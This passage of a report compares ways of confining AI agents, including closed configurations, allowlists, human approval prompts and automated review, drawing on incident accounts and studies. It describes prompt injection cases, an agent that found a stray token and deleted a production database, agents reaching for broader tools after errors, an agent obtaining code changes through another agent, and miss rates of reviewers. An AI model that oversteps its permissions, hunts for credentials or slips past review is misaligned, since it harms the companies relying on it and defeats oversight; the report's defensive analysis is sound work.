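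Many of the restrictions in a closed configuration would have made no difference, because nobody had planted instructions and no data left the company. As far as either account shows, the agent complied with Meta's Rule of Two, since it could reach sensitive systems and change them but hadn't read anything hostile. Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes. Egress control might not have helped either, because a company that keeps its database at Railway has good reason to approve Railway's address.

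Clinton advises anyone who fears losing a production database to remove the delete function from the agent's tools. That alone wouldn't have protected PocketOS, because the agent used the token to send its request directly to Railway's programming interface. A written rule didn't prevent the deletion either. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a standing rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it.

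The rule against new credentials would have stopped the deletion if PocketOS had kept every credential not issued for the task out of the agent's reach. Clinton says that at Anthropic, an agent's environment should never contain a credential worth stealing. In remote sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a separate relay adds credentials to requests for connected services, so they never enter the agent's environment. In a similar environment, the PocketOS agent would have searched for a token and found none. The company would have lost the automatic repair, and an engineer would have had to look into the mismatch.

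A narrower token might also have prevented the deletion, though this is less certain. Railway already offered tokens limited to one project, or to one environment within it, such as a test copy. But a token for changing the web domains of live services may need access to the production environment, where the agent could still use it to delete the database. To prevent that, the token would also have to limit which actions the agent could take.

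After the incident, Railway changed its interface so that volume deletions take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did on its website. Railway (2026) linked the change to the incident. A delay doesn't block the agent's ordinary work, because no request is refused, and it gives people time to undo a mistake. It does little against data theft, since nobody can recall data that has already reached an attacker.

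### Harm within the permitted actions

Even if a company blocked every way for its agent to send data out, the agent could still read text written by an attacker. OpenAI warns that hidden instructions in an uploaded file can still cause an incorrect answer. Suppose a supplier's document contains a hidden line with a new bank account number, and an agent that can't make payments or send anything includes the number in its summary. A clerk who trusts the summary then pays the attacker, even though every restriction on the agent worked.

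Hostile text can also affect an agent after the task ends. Many agents keep a memory of earlier work, and Frontier Model Forum describes how attackers can plant false information there. The agent may keep acting on that information long after the original source is gone. Lockdown Mode leaves ChatGPT's memory as it is, so planted information could remain there until the user turns the mode off for a chat, which reopens the routes by which data can leave.

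Reading sensitive data is irreversible too, because the agent can repeat the data in any draft, internal message or note to its own memory that it is still allowed to write. A safer approach is to start a new session with an empty context before the agent handles untrusted material. Meta also describes a one-way switch within a session, in which the agent first researches on the web and then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal records. The agent can't go back online afterwards to check a fact, which slows some kinds of research.

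Some harm comes from combinations of permitted actions. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read public bug reports, read private code and submit proposed changes. A coding agent might ordinarily need each of these functions. But anyone can write a public bug report, and outsiders may be able to see a proposed change, so the three functions together were enough to steal private code. An administrator who reviewed them separately could reasonably have approved them all.

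Anthropic found a harmless combination of this kind in its own operations. Its security team uses an agent to help with incidents. The agent could read production logs, post in Slack (a workplace messaging service) and draft a document about the incident afterwards, but it couldn't edit or delete anything. Before using it, the team had looked for the worst possible outcome, and the worst they thought of was the agent posting some mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted Slack channel.

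In November 2025 the team replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. Soon afterwards, the agent found the cause of an incident before the person responsible for handling it had arrived. The agent had no access to the code. In its logged reasoning, it noted that it had finished its assigned work and considered fixing the fault as well. It then sent a Slack message to another agent that could write code and asked for a fix. The other agent prepared one, and a person reviewed it before it went into production.

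The agent had not exceeded its permissions. It could post in Slack, and because an agent with other permissions was reading the messages, it could in effect have code written. Clinton concludes that companies should limit agents' access and actions without relying on what they believe current models can do. The team's controls worked at the critical step, since nothing could reach production without human review, and Anthropic now uses such exchanges between agents routinely. Still, this is a company's own account of a case that ended well, and the company had missed this possibility in its earlier review.

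A closed configuration would have blocked the request to the coding agent, because no person had delegated that work. The person on duty would have arrived to find a diagnosis but no proposed repair. To enforce that block, Anthropic would have had to check who could receive each Slack message, because permission to use Slack covered messages to both people and other agents.

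## How allowlists differ from a closed configuration

Anthropic's permission for its incident agent to use Slack is a typical allowlist entry. Allowlists and closed configurations both block everything by default and allow only what someone has listed. They differ in how much each entry covers, how long it lasts, and whether the system checks on every call that the action is still part of the task.

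### What one entry covers

An allowlist entry can name a tool, a command, a command's arguments or a destination. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepts entries at several of these levels. In Anthropic's examples, one rule permits only the exact command `npm run build`, which prepares software for use. Another permits any command that begins with `npm run`, and a third permits fetching pages from a single web domain.

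Broad allowlist entries often permit more than their names suggest. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and servers. Its tool policy filters tools by name, not by their side effects, according to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*. If an administrator removes the tool for writing files but leaves the one for running commands, the agent can still change files with a command.

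Administrators can also limit arguments, for example by letting the agent use Python only to run a file called `safe.py`. But OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains that if the list also has an entry for Python without such a limit, a command that fails the narrow entry can still pass under the broad one. The narrow entry also matches only the file's name, so the company has to keep the agent from editing the file.

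In a closed configuration, a permission ends with the task, while an allowlist entry usually stays in place afterward. Choosing "always allow" in OpenClaw creates a permission that lasts until someone revokes it, although administrators can set an expiry date for permissions given to scheduled jobs. Revoking a saved permission for an MCP tool takes effect only after a restart or in a new session.

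OpenClaw checks an approved command again just before running it, and refuses to run it if the program or script has changed since the approval. A scheduled job loses its permission if the command differs by even a single byte. These checks stop an attacker from swapping one command for another, but they don't verify that the current task needs the command.

### Permission and asking are separate choices

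A list doesn't settle what happens to an unlisted action. OpenClaw has one setting for which commands may run (deny, allowlist or full) and another for when to ask a person (never, when a command is unlisted, or always). It now encourages people to choose a single mode that stands for a pair of these settings. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* gives five:

| Mode | Permission | Asking | What happens to an unlisted command |
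|---|---|---|---|
| deny | deny | never | OpenClaw refuses it, along with every other command |
| allowlist | allowlist | never | OpenClaw refuses it silently |
| ask | allowlist | when unlisted | A person decides |
| auto | allowlist | when unlisted | A reviewing model allows it, refuses it or passes it to a person |
| full | full | never | It runs |

No mode requires a person to confirm every command, listed or not, so a company that wants this still has to use the two older settings.

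The allowlist and ask modes can use the same list and differ only in whether anyone can approve an exception. Claude Code offers the same choice. In its manual mode, it shows a prompt when no rule covers an action. In `dontAsk` mode, which Anthropic recommends for automated jobs and restricted environments, it blocks every action that would have triggered a prompt.

An allowlist with asking switched off is therefore close to a closed configuration, but its permissions aren't tied to a task. If the invoice agent's list includes payments because the agent pays invoices on Fridays, it can also make payments on a Tuesday when the clerk has only asked for a summary of overdue accounts.

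An agent that works overnight in ask mode is as restricted as one in allowlist mode if no one is available to answer, because OpenClaw then refuses by default. But OpenClaw's default settings let the agent run any command on the user's machine without asking, so a company that leaves them unchanged has no allowlist for commands. The OpenClaw project describes this default as intentional for a single trusted user who runs their own agent. Its hardened configuration blocks such commands, and the project advises users to begin with the smallest access that works.

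### A refund under two kinds of rule

For some tasks, even the shortest workable list of allowed tools is unsafe. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. The agent needs two tools, one for reading transactions and one for sending money. A list with only those tools keeps the agent from sending email, but lets it send any sum to anyone, any number of times. An attacker who hijacked the agent could therefore steal money using only the allowed tools.

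Fixed limits on the arguments don't solve the problem, because the user didn't specify the recipient or the amount, and the agent gets both from the transactions it reads. A limit of $500 per payment would reduce the loss, but the money could still go to the attacker.

Sapien, a policy engine that Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, can tie the payment to what the agent has just read. In simplified notation, the rule is:

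list_transactions@past . send_money(recipient and amount from past)

`@past` stores the result of the first call, and the dot means "then". The agent can't pay before it has read the transactions, and it can't pay a stranger or make up an amount. It also can't pay twice, because the rule contains only one payment. Tiffany and colleagues call such a rule stateful because what the agent may do next depends on what it has already done and seen.

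### How Sapien writes and enforces a policy

Sapien creates a new policy for each task before the agent starts work. A language model drafts the policy from the user's request and the documentation for the available tools, then checks the draft against a list of likely mistakes and corrects it. The model receives no emails, web pages or company records at this stage, so an attacker can't influence the policy by hiding instructions in them.

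In Sapien, ordinary software checks each call the agent proposes against the policy and the calls made so far. If the call doesn't fit, the software blocks it and reports the failed condition to the agent. The agent can try another way, but Sapien doesn't let the user approve the blocked call. This makes Sapien a closed configuration with very fine-grained entries. Tiffany and colleagues note that a company could still require human confirmation for high-stakes actions that the policy permits.

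Some tasks become clear only after the agent has started. If a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the first policy permits only fetching that page. Sapien then writes a further policy from the page's contents. The user has asked for outside text to shape what the agent may do in this way, but it means that anyone who can edit the list can add a task.

Other conditions are hard to express in code, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. Sapien checks these by asking a language model a narrow yes-or-no question. An attacker might cause the model to answer wrongly, but the fixed conditions would still apply, so a misleading summary could go only to the recipient the user named.

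### What the Sapien tests found

Tiffany and colleagues compared an agent without a policy, one under Sapien, and one with an allowlist of tool names. A language model wrote a new allowlist for each task, so the list was narrower than one a company keeps for months. The comparison therefore mainly shows the effect of finer entries.

The researchers tested four Google and Anthropic models on two collections of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking systems. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks across 32 applications with more than 600 tools. All four models attempted every AgentDojo task and a random 20 of the Toolathlon tasks. Because of the cost, only Gemini 3.8 Flash attempted all 108.

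| Measure | No policy | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: tasks completed, out of 97 | Baseline | 0–2 fewer | 1–5 fewer |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks: successful runs, out of 80 | 45 | Fewer than Sapien overall | 43 |
| AgentDojo: attacks ruled out | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks: attacks ruled out | 0% | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks: attacks ruled out | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
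| Toolathlon, all tasks: average time per task | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

On the full Toolathlon set, Sapien's success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. The allowlist did worse than Sapien with every model except Claude Opus 5, where the two tied. These gaps are small, and even the unrestricted agents failed 35 of the 80 runs on the shorter set, so a difference of two runs may be due to chance.

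The agent completed less work with a coarse allowlist than with a strict policy because an allowlist has to permit a tool for every purpose or not at all. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The model writing the allowlist left out the email tool because that tool could leak data, and the task failed when one of the items called for a reply. With Sapien, the policy permitted a reply to the sender only, once the agent had read the list.

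Sapien also caused false denials, usually because the policy was based on a wrong guess about the data. One policy used the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". Another blocked an update to a rent "standing order" because the bank had stored it as a single payment. On Toolathlon, agents got past 84% of refusals with one retry. On AgentDojo, agents made a permitted call after only 17 of 54 refusals, because most of the refusals blocked the only action that would complete the task.

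The security results are analytical. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent, then looked for any sequence of permitted calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that the attacker could fool every check that relied on a language model. Under these assumptions, an agent without a policy scores zero, although in practice many models resist many attacks. The percentages therefore measure how tightly the policies confine an agent, and give little indication of how often real attacks would succeed.

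The results also depend on what the attacker wants. An allowlist helps only when the attack needs a tool that the task doesn't. That was true of most AgentDojo attacks, so the allowlist did well there. The researchers used AgentDojo's existing attacks, but they wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves and aimed them at tools each task required, which favours Sapien. Still, an attacker who wants money from a payment agent will use the payment tool, so the Toolathlon figures are probably the better guide for core business systems.

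Of the attacks that Sapien still allowed, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of text. In one, the agent was supposed to summarise interview feedback, and the attacker wanted it to describe a rejected candidate as a "strong hire". The agent would use the right tool to write the right file, and only the file's contents would be false. In most of the other Toolathlon cases, the policy was looser than necessary. For example, it might allow changes anywhere in a folder when the task concerned one file.

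A vague request also produces a loose policy. If the user says only "handle my inbox", Sapien has little information to work from and permits a wide range of actions. Tools that run arbitrary code are even harder to confine, because their single argument can be any program. The researchers removed one such tool from every agent on Toolathlon before they began.

### How lists grow too broad

Developers often put this kind of tool on their allowlists. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. It also reported that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever program it receives. An agent that can use Python freely can write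 a program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere, even if the allowlist contains no command for either.

Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of users with a rule. Almost half had in effect given up on the allowlist under the first reading, and about a quarter under the second. Either way, Anthropic found that the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. Anthropic published these figures to argue for automated review, but they reflect poorly on its earlier design.

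Lists grow this way partly because each new entry removes an interruption. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes asking about every unlisted command as "noisy for busy agents". When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, which tests a piece of software, the user can choose never to be asked again about `npm test` followed by anything. The choice makes sense at the time, but according to Anthropic's documentation it saves a rule that also applies to future sessions, so the permission remains after the task ends.

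Datawhale's *The Security Sandbox*, a community tutorial on OpenClaw, treats the growth of an allowlist as an advantage. It recommends asking for confirmation of unlisted commands because nobody can know in advance which ones an agent will need, and each confirmation adds to the list. This is a reasonable way to build a list from scratch, but the list then includes everything someone once approved, which may be far more than the current task needs.

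OpenClaw has since narrowed its saved entries. "Always allow" now covers only the exact command in the folder where the user approved it, and an update in August 2026 deactivated older entries that had no such limit. As a result, users see more prompts. Saved permissions for MCP tools are still broad, though. Each one covers a tool with any arguments, which would recreate the refund problem for a payment tool.

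In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions. While this mode is on, Claude Code ignores allowlist rules that effectively let the agent run any code, such as those for interpreters, but keeps narrow ones. The broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

### Agents that choose more power than they need

An overly broad allowlist entry would matter less if agents used a narrower tool whenever one was enough. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as databases, business and healthcare. In each scenario, the agent has three tools with narrow access and three with broad access, and any of the six can complete the task. For a question about a calendar, one tool might read only the calendar and another the user's whole workspace, including email.

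The researchers made the narrow tools fail temporarily with errors unrelated to access, such as a lost connection. They counted how often an agent used a broad tool within five turns while it still had an untried narrow one. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Failures led the agents to seek broader access. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 after trying two. Similarly, the PocketOS agent looked for another token after it hit a credential error.

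Instructions to prefer narrow tools helped, but less so once tools began to fail. Extra training on choosing narrow tools worked better, bringing Qwen3-8B down to 27.0%. Ordinary safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, slightly improved one model's choice of tools and made another's worse.

Yang and colleagues used simulated tools and some models older than those in the Sapien tests, so the rates may not hold for a current agent at work. Given the pattern they found, though, adding a narrow tool to an allowlist does little good if the broad tool stays available, because the agent may switch to the broad one at the first error.

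### How little access a task needs

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) estimates how much access office tasks require. He had a language model write 600 requests that employees of a fictional software company might make, then had a model label each with the fewest permissions it needed from a list of 15, such as reading the database or sending email outside the company. A typical task needed two to four.

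Noyan proposes to grant permissions in three steps:

granted = (role limit ∩ task needs) − forbidden combinations

The symbol ∩ means that a permission must be in both sets. The role limit is the most permissions a department may have, and a separate model predicts which ones the task needs. The last step removes dangerous pairs of permissions. For example, an agent that can read the database may not also email outsiders, whatever the task. An ordinary allowlist for a department applies only the role limit, so an agent asked to summarise one internal page would get every permission the department has.

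Even the role limits were hard to get right. In the first version, 46 of the generated requests needed something the employee's department wasn't allowed. Most of these requests were reasonable, but the policy didn't let engineers read email, for instance, or let the finance department use the ticketing system. In a closed configuration, each of these gaps would have produced false denials. After Noyan revised the policy and generated the requests again, 3 such cases remained. He also suggests first running the system in an observation mode that records what it would have refused but lets the agent carry on.

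The labels seem fairly reliable. On a sample of 60 tasks, agreement between an expert reviewer's labels and the model's on individual permissions had a Cohen's κ of 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement and the measure corrects for chance. Still, the labels differed on at least one permission in a third of the tasks. After rechecking, the reviewer attributed half of those disagreements to human error. There was only one reviewer, the tasks are synthetic, and Noyan hasn't yet tested the full system on working agents.

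This design has the most trouble with tasks that need more access as they proceed. An engineer might ask an agent to investigate a fault, which at first means reading a ticket. The ticket may point to the source code, and the agent may then have to run that code to reproduce the fault. Noyan's model uses only the original request, so it must either grant all this access at the start or let the task fail. Sapien can extend a policy during a task, but only at points the policy already provides for.

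## How human confirmation differs, and how well it works

An agent often turns out to need more access partway through a task, and human confirmation lets it request that access. The harness holds the agent's proposed tool call while a person reads a description of it and approves or rejects it. If the person approves, the call runs; otherwise, the agent receives the refusal as text and may look for another way to finish the task.

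A closed configuration has no such pause, so it would refuse the invoice agent's subscription renewal. With human confirmation, someone can approve the renewal, so an unforeseen but legitimate action is only briefly delayed. But the limit is only as good as the judgment of whoever answers, and an attacker who has hijacked the agent needs just one careless approval. A closed configuration avoids this risk because nobody can approve an action it blocks.

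Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026. They argue that people have to stay involved because only the user knows what they meant. Deleting all temporary files may be harmless in one project and damaging in another, and a request rarely contains enough detail for a model to tell which. But they consider the current form of approval badly designed, since a single programming task can produce dozens of approval prompts.

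Products also differ in which actions they ask users to approve. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes acted without asking, for example by creating an email draft, and users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. ChatGPT asked every time in ordinary chat, but its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, gave users no chance to approve or deny anything. A company that relies on confirmation should therefore test which actions trigger a prompt.

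### Approving an action, a plan or a rule

A person can approve a single action, a whole plan or a standing rule. People who approve single actions can see exact details, such as the payee and the amount, but they may have to answer many times a day. Approving a plan takes one decision, made while changing course is still easy, but the agent may later depart from the plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) report in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experienced developers tend to assume an agent will do what its plan describes. Unless software checks each call against the plan, the person who approved it is relying on that assumption.

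A standing rule covers a kind of action in advance. A rule that always allows it works like an allowlist entry, and a rule that never allows it works like a closed configuration. A rule to ask each time leaves the decision to a person when the action comes up.

People reject plans far more often than single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Developers may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, rather than for safety reasons. The figures are some evidence that people engage with plans, but they don't show whether people would notice a dangerous step in one.

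### What 1,053 testers noticed

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure whether people notice a dangerous request, and published the results in August 2026. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

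The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated review in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

The testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This decline is known as approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention. Asking the testers less often would have helped, but it wouldn't have made them reliable, because they missed about five out of six dangerous commands even at the start.

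Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't protecting their own code or their employer's data, and people with more at stake might read more carefully. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode would have stopped in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer can catch every danger by refusing everything. All of this evidence comes from coding. A clerk may find a payee and an amount easier to judge than a line of shell commands, so the 13.6% may not apply to finance or personnel work.

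Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

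### Why reviewers stop reading

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears people down. A reviewer is usually also the user, who wants the task finished, and must follow a long stream of actions and judge each one as an expert would. Mitchell and colleagues' argument draws on the "irony of automation", an idea from 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. The researchers advise companies to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep up their skills in the underlying work. Most of the research they cite concerns other kinds of automation, and the evidence on agents is still early.

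Software practitioners describe much the same experience. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

- 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.
- 20.6% said they approve by default.

One interviewee stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Another, with three hours left before a deadline, read none of them. Of the participants, 76.6% said they check more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. They were volunteers describing their own habits, and they may well overestimate how carefully they read.

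Their sense of risk is also better suited to preventing accidents than data theft. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to approve read-only access, which can still expose sensitive data. However, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

Rejecting a request can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. This ambiguity is less of a problem in a closed configuration, where nobody has to infer the agent's limits from a series of refusals.

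### When people write the rules themselves

If repeated prompts wear people down, one solution is to have them decide in advance which actions to allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people with no professional software background, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks and included buying a lounge pass and reading private messages.

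Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, they approved every action themselves. In the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to them. In the third, they set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Measure | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Self-written rules |
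|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The self-written rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action and 14.5 points less than the model with referral. Only the larger difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People who wrote their own rules felt no less in control than the others.

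The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under the rules, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions without blocking any necessary ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it. They couldn't have known this in advance, so choosing "ask" was reasonable.

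Yan's data don't show why people with rules approved more of what they were asked about, because the comparison includes only the actions that their own rules referred to them for approval. Yan also recruited some of these participants later, without random assignment, although the result was similar among those recruited at the start. The overreach was mostly mild. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and a traveller is entitled to buy a lounge pass. At work, the habit of approving overreach could commit a company to a contract.

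In the design with a model, the model referred ten actions to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task, and the participants allowed nearly half of those seven. A closed configuration would have refused all ten, which would have blocked all the overreach but also three of the eleven necessary actions.

### Showing reviewers the consequence

A person can read a prompt carefully and still lack the information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems.

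The missing information may also be in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and the confirmation prompt doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

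In November 2026 they published an experiment on whether a better display would help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each of them 12 requests to judge, half of which broke the user's instructions. Twenty people used each of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
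| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the invoice file, the last display showed that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. It didn't label the request as a violation.

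Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, the consequence display did 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People also took longer with the better displays and found them more demanding. At these speeds, 50 approvals would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 minutes with the consequence display.

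Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They worked under favourable conditions, with only 12 decisions to make and no other work to finish. Half the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than an office worker would see, so participants had good reason to stay alert.

The software that traces where each file came from can also block actions itself, much like a closed configuration. When Hossain and colleagues had it stop every action that broke the instructions or whose history it couldn't establish, unsafe results fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work. This was a separate test without human reviewers, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Still, it suggests that a company able to produce such a warning should consider whether a person needs to review the action at all.

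### How automated review works

Automated review keeps the pause before an action, but a model decides whether to allow it. In Claude Code, actions such as reading files and making routine edits within a project run without review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the remaining actions go to a reviewing model that works in two stages. The model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning toward blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the action again with more careful reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees, the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

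The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and hidden instructions in a document don't reach it directly. But the model also can't tell whether the agent took a detail such as a job number from a real record or made it up, so it couldn't check the recipient or amount of the refund in Sapien's example.

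When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic designed the model never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and companies can add their own prohibitions. Users can get past these limits only by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves, so for the agent the limits work like part of a closed configuration.

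Someone at Anthropic once asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode caught the mismatch. A tired employee might easily have approved it, since the role did provide the requested billing access.

OpenAI offers a similar feature in Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides whether Codex may take an action that crosses the boundary of its isolated environment. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Turning it on changes who reviews Codex's requests, but doesn't give Codex network access or more folders to write to.

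Automated review has spread quickly. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues surveyed the market and took the industry's reliance on people as evidence that models couldn't yet review actions alone. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, unless the settings specify otherwise. That weakens the argument from industry practice, but not the argument about intent. In Anthropic's own test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, auto mode missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action.

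### Independent tests of automated review

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on this weakness and found a much higher miss rate. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine technical work such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves open which items it covers, how far the effects may reach or how risky the work is. The agent made 253 changes, and the researchers judged whether each was within the user's permission.

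Auto mode missed 81.0% of the changes that went too far (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because it doesn't review routine kinds of changes, which made up 36.8% of the total. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper, reports that auto mode caught 27 of the changes that went too far and missed 115. Among the changes it did review, it still missed 70.3% of those that went too far, and it blocked 31.9% of those that were fine.

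Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks. Anthropic took its 52 actions from real work. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so a person had already recognised it as a problem. Ji and colleagues wrote requests in which permitted and forbidden actions look much alike. The commands in the August experiment were easier still, because they were clearly dangerous whatever the user had asked for. The results suggest that auto mode recognises dangerous commands well but is poor at working out how far a vague permission extends.

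Which figure matters more to a company depends on how its staff phrase their requests. An ordinary request like "Clear out the old supplier records" doesn't specify which records are old. Under a closed configuration, someone has to settle that when writing the grant, before the agent starts deleting.

Anthropic has improved auto mode since Ji and colleagues tested it in April. The AI safety company Apollo Research attacked it with artificial examples, and Anthropic says its changes cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence of the reviewer's effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. The effect of automated review is clearer in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03%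 of the time with full access and 5.83% with review. Anthropic commissioned both firms' work.

A later independent test in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable. The researchers ran coding agents on 682 tasks in which carrying out a reasonable request carelessly would cause harm, such as leaking a password. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without any approval step and 14.8% under auto mode. On another 102 tasks, in which a program the user had asked for also did hidden damage, the rates were 71.6% without approval and 62.7% under auto mode. The researchers used Anthropic's software but used other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so the results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about its performance with Claude.

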